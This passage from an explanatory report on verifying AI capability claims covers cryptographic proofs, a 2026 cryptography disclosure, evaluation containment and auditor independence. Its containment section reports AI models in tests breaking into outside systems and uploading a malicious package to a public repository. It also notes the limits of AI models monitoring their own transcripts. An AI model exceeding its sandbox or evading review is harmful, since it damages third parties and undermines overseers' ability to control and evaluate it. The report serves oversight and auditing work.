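2. The outsider tosses a coin.
3. On heads, the laboratory reveals 6, and she checks that its square leaves 36.
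4. On tails, it reveals 6 × 10 = 60. She checks that 60² and 36 × 23 leave the same remainder, 58.

She can't work out the secret number from either answer alone. A cheat can prepare an answer for heads or for tails but not for both, so he has a 50% chance of passing each round. If each round uses a new random number, his chance of passing 20 rounds is less than one in a million.

A laboratory could in principle build such a proof for anything a computer can check, including the claim that a certain input crashes a certain program, but a proof about a large program can require an enormous amount of computation. A hash commitment to a vulnerability report, like those Anthropic posted for some of Mythos Preview's discoveries, is much simpler. But it proves very little until the software's maintainers fix the flaw and the company can publish the report, since the hash of a worthless report would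 look just as convincing.

These methods show that a result exists, but not whether a model or a person found it, how many attempts it took or what it cost. They also can't support a claim that a model is unable to do something, because there is no answer to check. Biological claims are even harder to verify, since an outsider can't quickly calculate whether a laboratory protocol would produce a working virus.

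### The cryptography statement of December 2026

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they had found weaknesses in the mathematics underlying some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their joint statement (Anthropic, 2026), researchers at the two companies made the findings separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it on what to disclose. They named no algorithm and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

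Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had already given the public some reason to believe this. On 2 December, US agencies warned that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting cryptography now in use. The next day, the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid". Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* that the agency had learned of it from its US partner through classified channels. Whitehouse referred questions about who made the discovery to the US National Security Agency (NSA). Two days later, the companies said the US warning was about their findings.

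The NCSC belongs to GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so it has the expertise to judge such a result. Its confirmation makes it very unlikely that the companies invented or misunderstood the weakness. But the NCSC confirmed only part of what readers may infer from the announcement.

| Claim | Public support |
|---|---|
| The weakness is real and new | Confirmed by the NCSC |
| It affects algorithms in current use | Confirmed by the NCSC and US agencies |
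| It poses no immediate threat to the public | The companies' statement and a notice from three US agencies |
| The companies made their findings separately | The companies' word |
| AI did most of the work | Not stated |

Even government agencies described the danger differently. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) reports that the three US agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. One of them, the NSA, issued its own notice the same day calling the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". Both statements could be accurate if the weakness matters mainly for secrets that must stay safe for many years, but outsiders can't tell whether that is the case.

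The statement credits researchers who were testing the models but doesn't say how much the models contributed, which is the most important omission for a capability claim. A model might have found the main idea alone, or a team of cryptographers might have used it to check calculations. The companies could describe the division of work without naming an algorithm. They could also have posted hashes of their findings with the statement, which would let them prove later what each had known on 5 December.

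A public challenge would have been riskier, because if the companies had forged a digital signature that an outsider chose, attackers would have learned which type of signature was weak. The NSA or NCSC could set such a challenge in private and announce only whether the companies had succeeded. If the weakness makes an attack easier but still impractical, the companies could demonstrate it on a shortened key.

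Readers know much less about these findings than about METR's work at Anthropic. METR published its estimate, its uncertainty and a list of missing evidence, while the NCSC said little more than that the findings were "new" and "valid". Withholding details may be justified when they could help someone break encryption now in use. They should become easier to publish once organisations have moved to the newer standards, which the weaknesses don't affect. Both companies plan to finish their own move in the first half of 2027.

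### Containment

A test of hacking ability can do real damage if the model reaches the internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into outside systems during tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems. Internet access can also spoil the measurement, because the model may find solutions online. Before the model starts, an evaluator should try to reach the internet from inside the test environment, and should block and record connections at a point the model can't control. Trask and colleagues speculate that an enclave could stop a model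 that altered its own software, because the software's hash would no longer match the attestation. That wouldn't stop a model from misusing a connection the approved software allowed.

### Who checks, and who pays

When the public can't see the evidence, it has to rely on the evaluator's judgement and independence. But Staufer and colleagues found that evaluation reports rarely say how the developer chose and paid the evaluators. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment but did receive free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data. AVERI refuses cash from leading AI companies and their executives, and took no compensation for the Gemini pilot. It does accept free use of models from several companies, including Google DeepMind. Free access is less troubling than a fee, but a company can still withdraw it from an evaluator whose findings it dislikes.

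These arrangements depend on donors, who may not be willing to pay for audits of every leading developer every year. AVERI's director, Miles Brundage, who previously worked at OpenAI, has suggested that companies contribute to a common fund, or that "auditees can pay but not select" their auditor. Either would weaken the auditor's usual incentive to please the client. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) also proposes that auditors disclose financial relationships and wait before moving between auditing and industry jobs. It recommends an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation.

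An auditor's independence depends on more than money. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on each of three things: who controls and pays the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system under audit, and whether anyone could have altered the evidence. The overall grade is the lowest of the three.

Shared technology is a serious problem when AI does the checking. A blind spot in one model is likely to appear in another from the same family. If n AI reviewers have errors with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth only

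n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. With ρ = 0.5, even a thousand reviewers are worth slightly less than two. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families provided roughly two independent votes, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.44. This is a reason for caution about Anthropic's search for escaped cybersecurity tests, in which Claude examined transcripts of Claude's own behaviour. A different company's model, or people checking a random sample, might notice failures that Claude overlooks.

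METR's review of Anthropic would probably earn a grade of only 1 for evidence, because the company kept the records and could in theory have changed them before METR arrived, though there is no sign that it did. The overall grade would therefore also be at most 1, however good METR's analysis was. The scale measures independence, not quality, so it can seem harsh on a review that took eleven weeks. An enclave that no party to the test controlled could get the top grade for evidence even if the questions in it were useless.

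Brundage and colleagues use four AI Assurance Levels to describe how much confidence a whole audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and mostly examine a single system. Level 1 matches best practice as of January 2026, when the paper was written, and Brundage and colleagues recommend it as a minimum for all developers of leading models. Level 2 gives auditors more private information and covers the whole company, including its security and decision-making. Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced companies to reach Level 2 soon, but consider Levels 3 and 4 infeasible for now. At Level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

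METR's work at Anthropic had some level 2 features, such as interviews and extensive internal data, but it addressed one question and did not assess the whole company. The Gemini pilot tested a technique that higher levels may need. An audit at any level can go out of date when the company changes its model or software. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each finding to include the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions no longer apply.

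The law is beginning to require outside checks. Illinois's SB 315, signed on 6 July 2026, applies to companies that develop leading models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue. From 1 January 2028, they must commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary. In the European Union, companies that sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. Carly Tryens of AVERI, which supported the Illinois bill, argues that such rules require security and privacy during audits but give little guidance on how to achieve them.

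Illinois requires audits of compliance, so an auditor may find that a company followed its safety procedures without establishing that the company's conclusions about a model were correct. The European requirement addresses the evaluation more directly, but an evaluator with adequate access may still have to keep the most informative results private.
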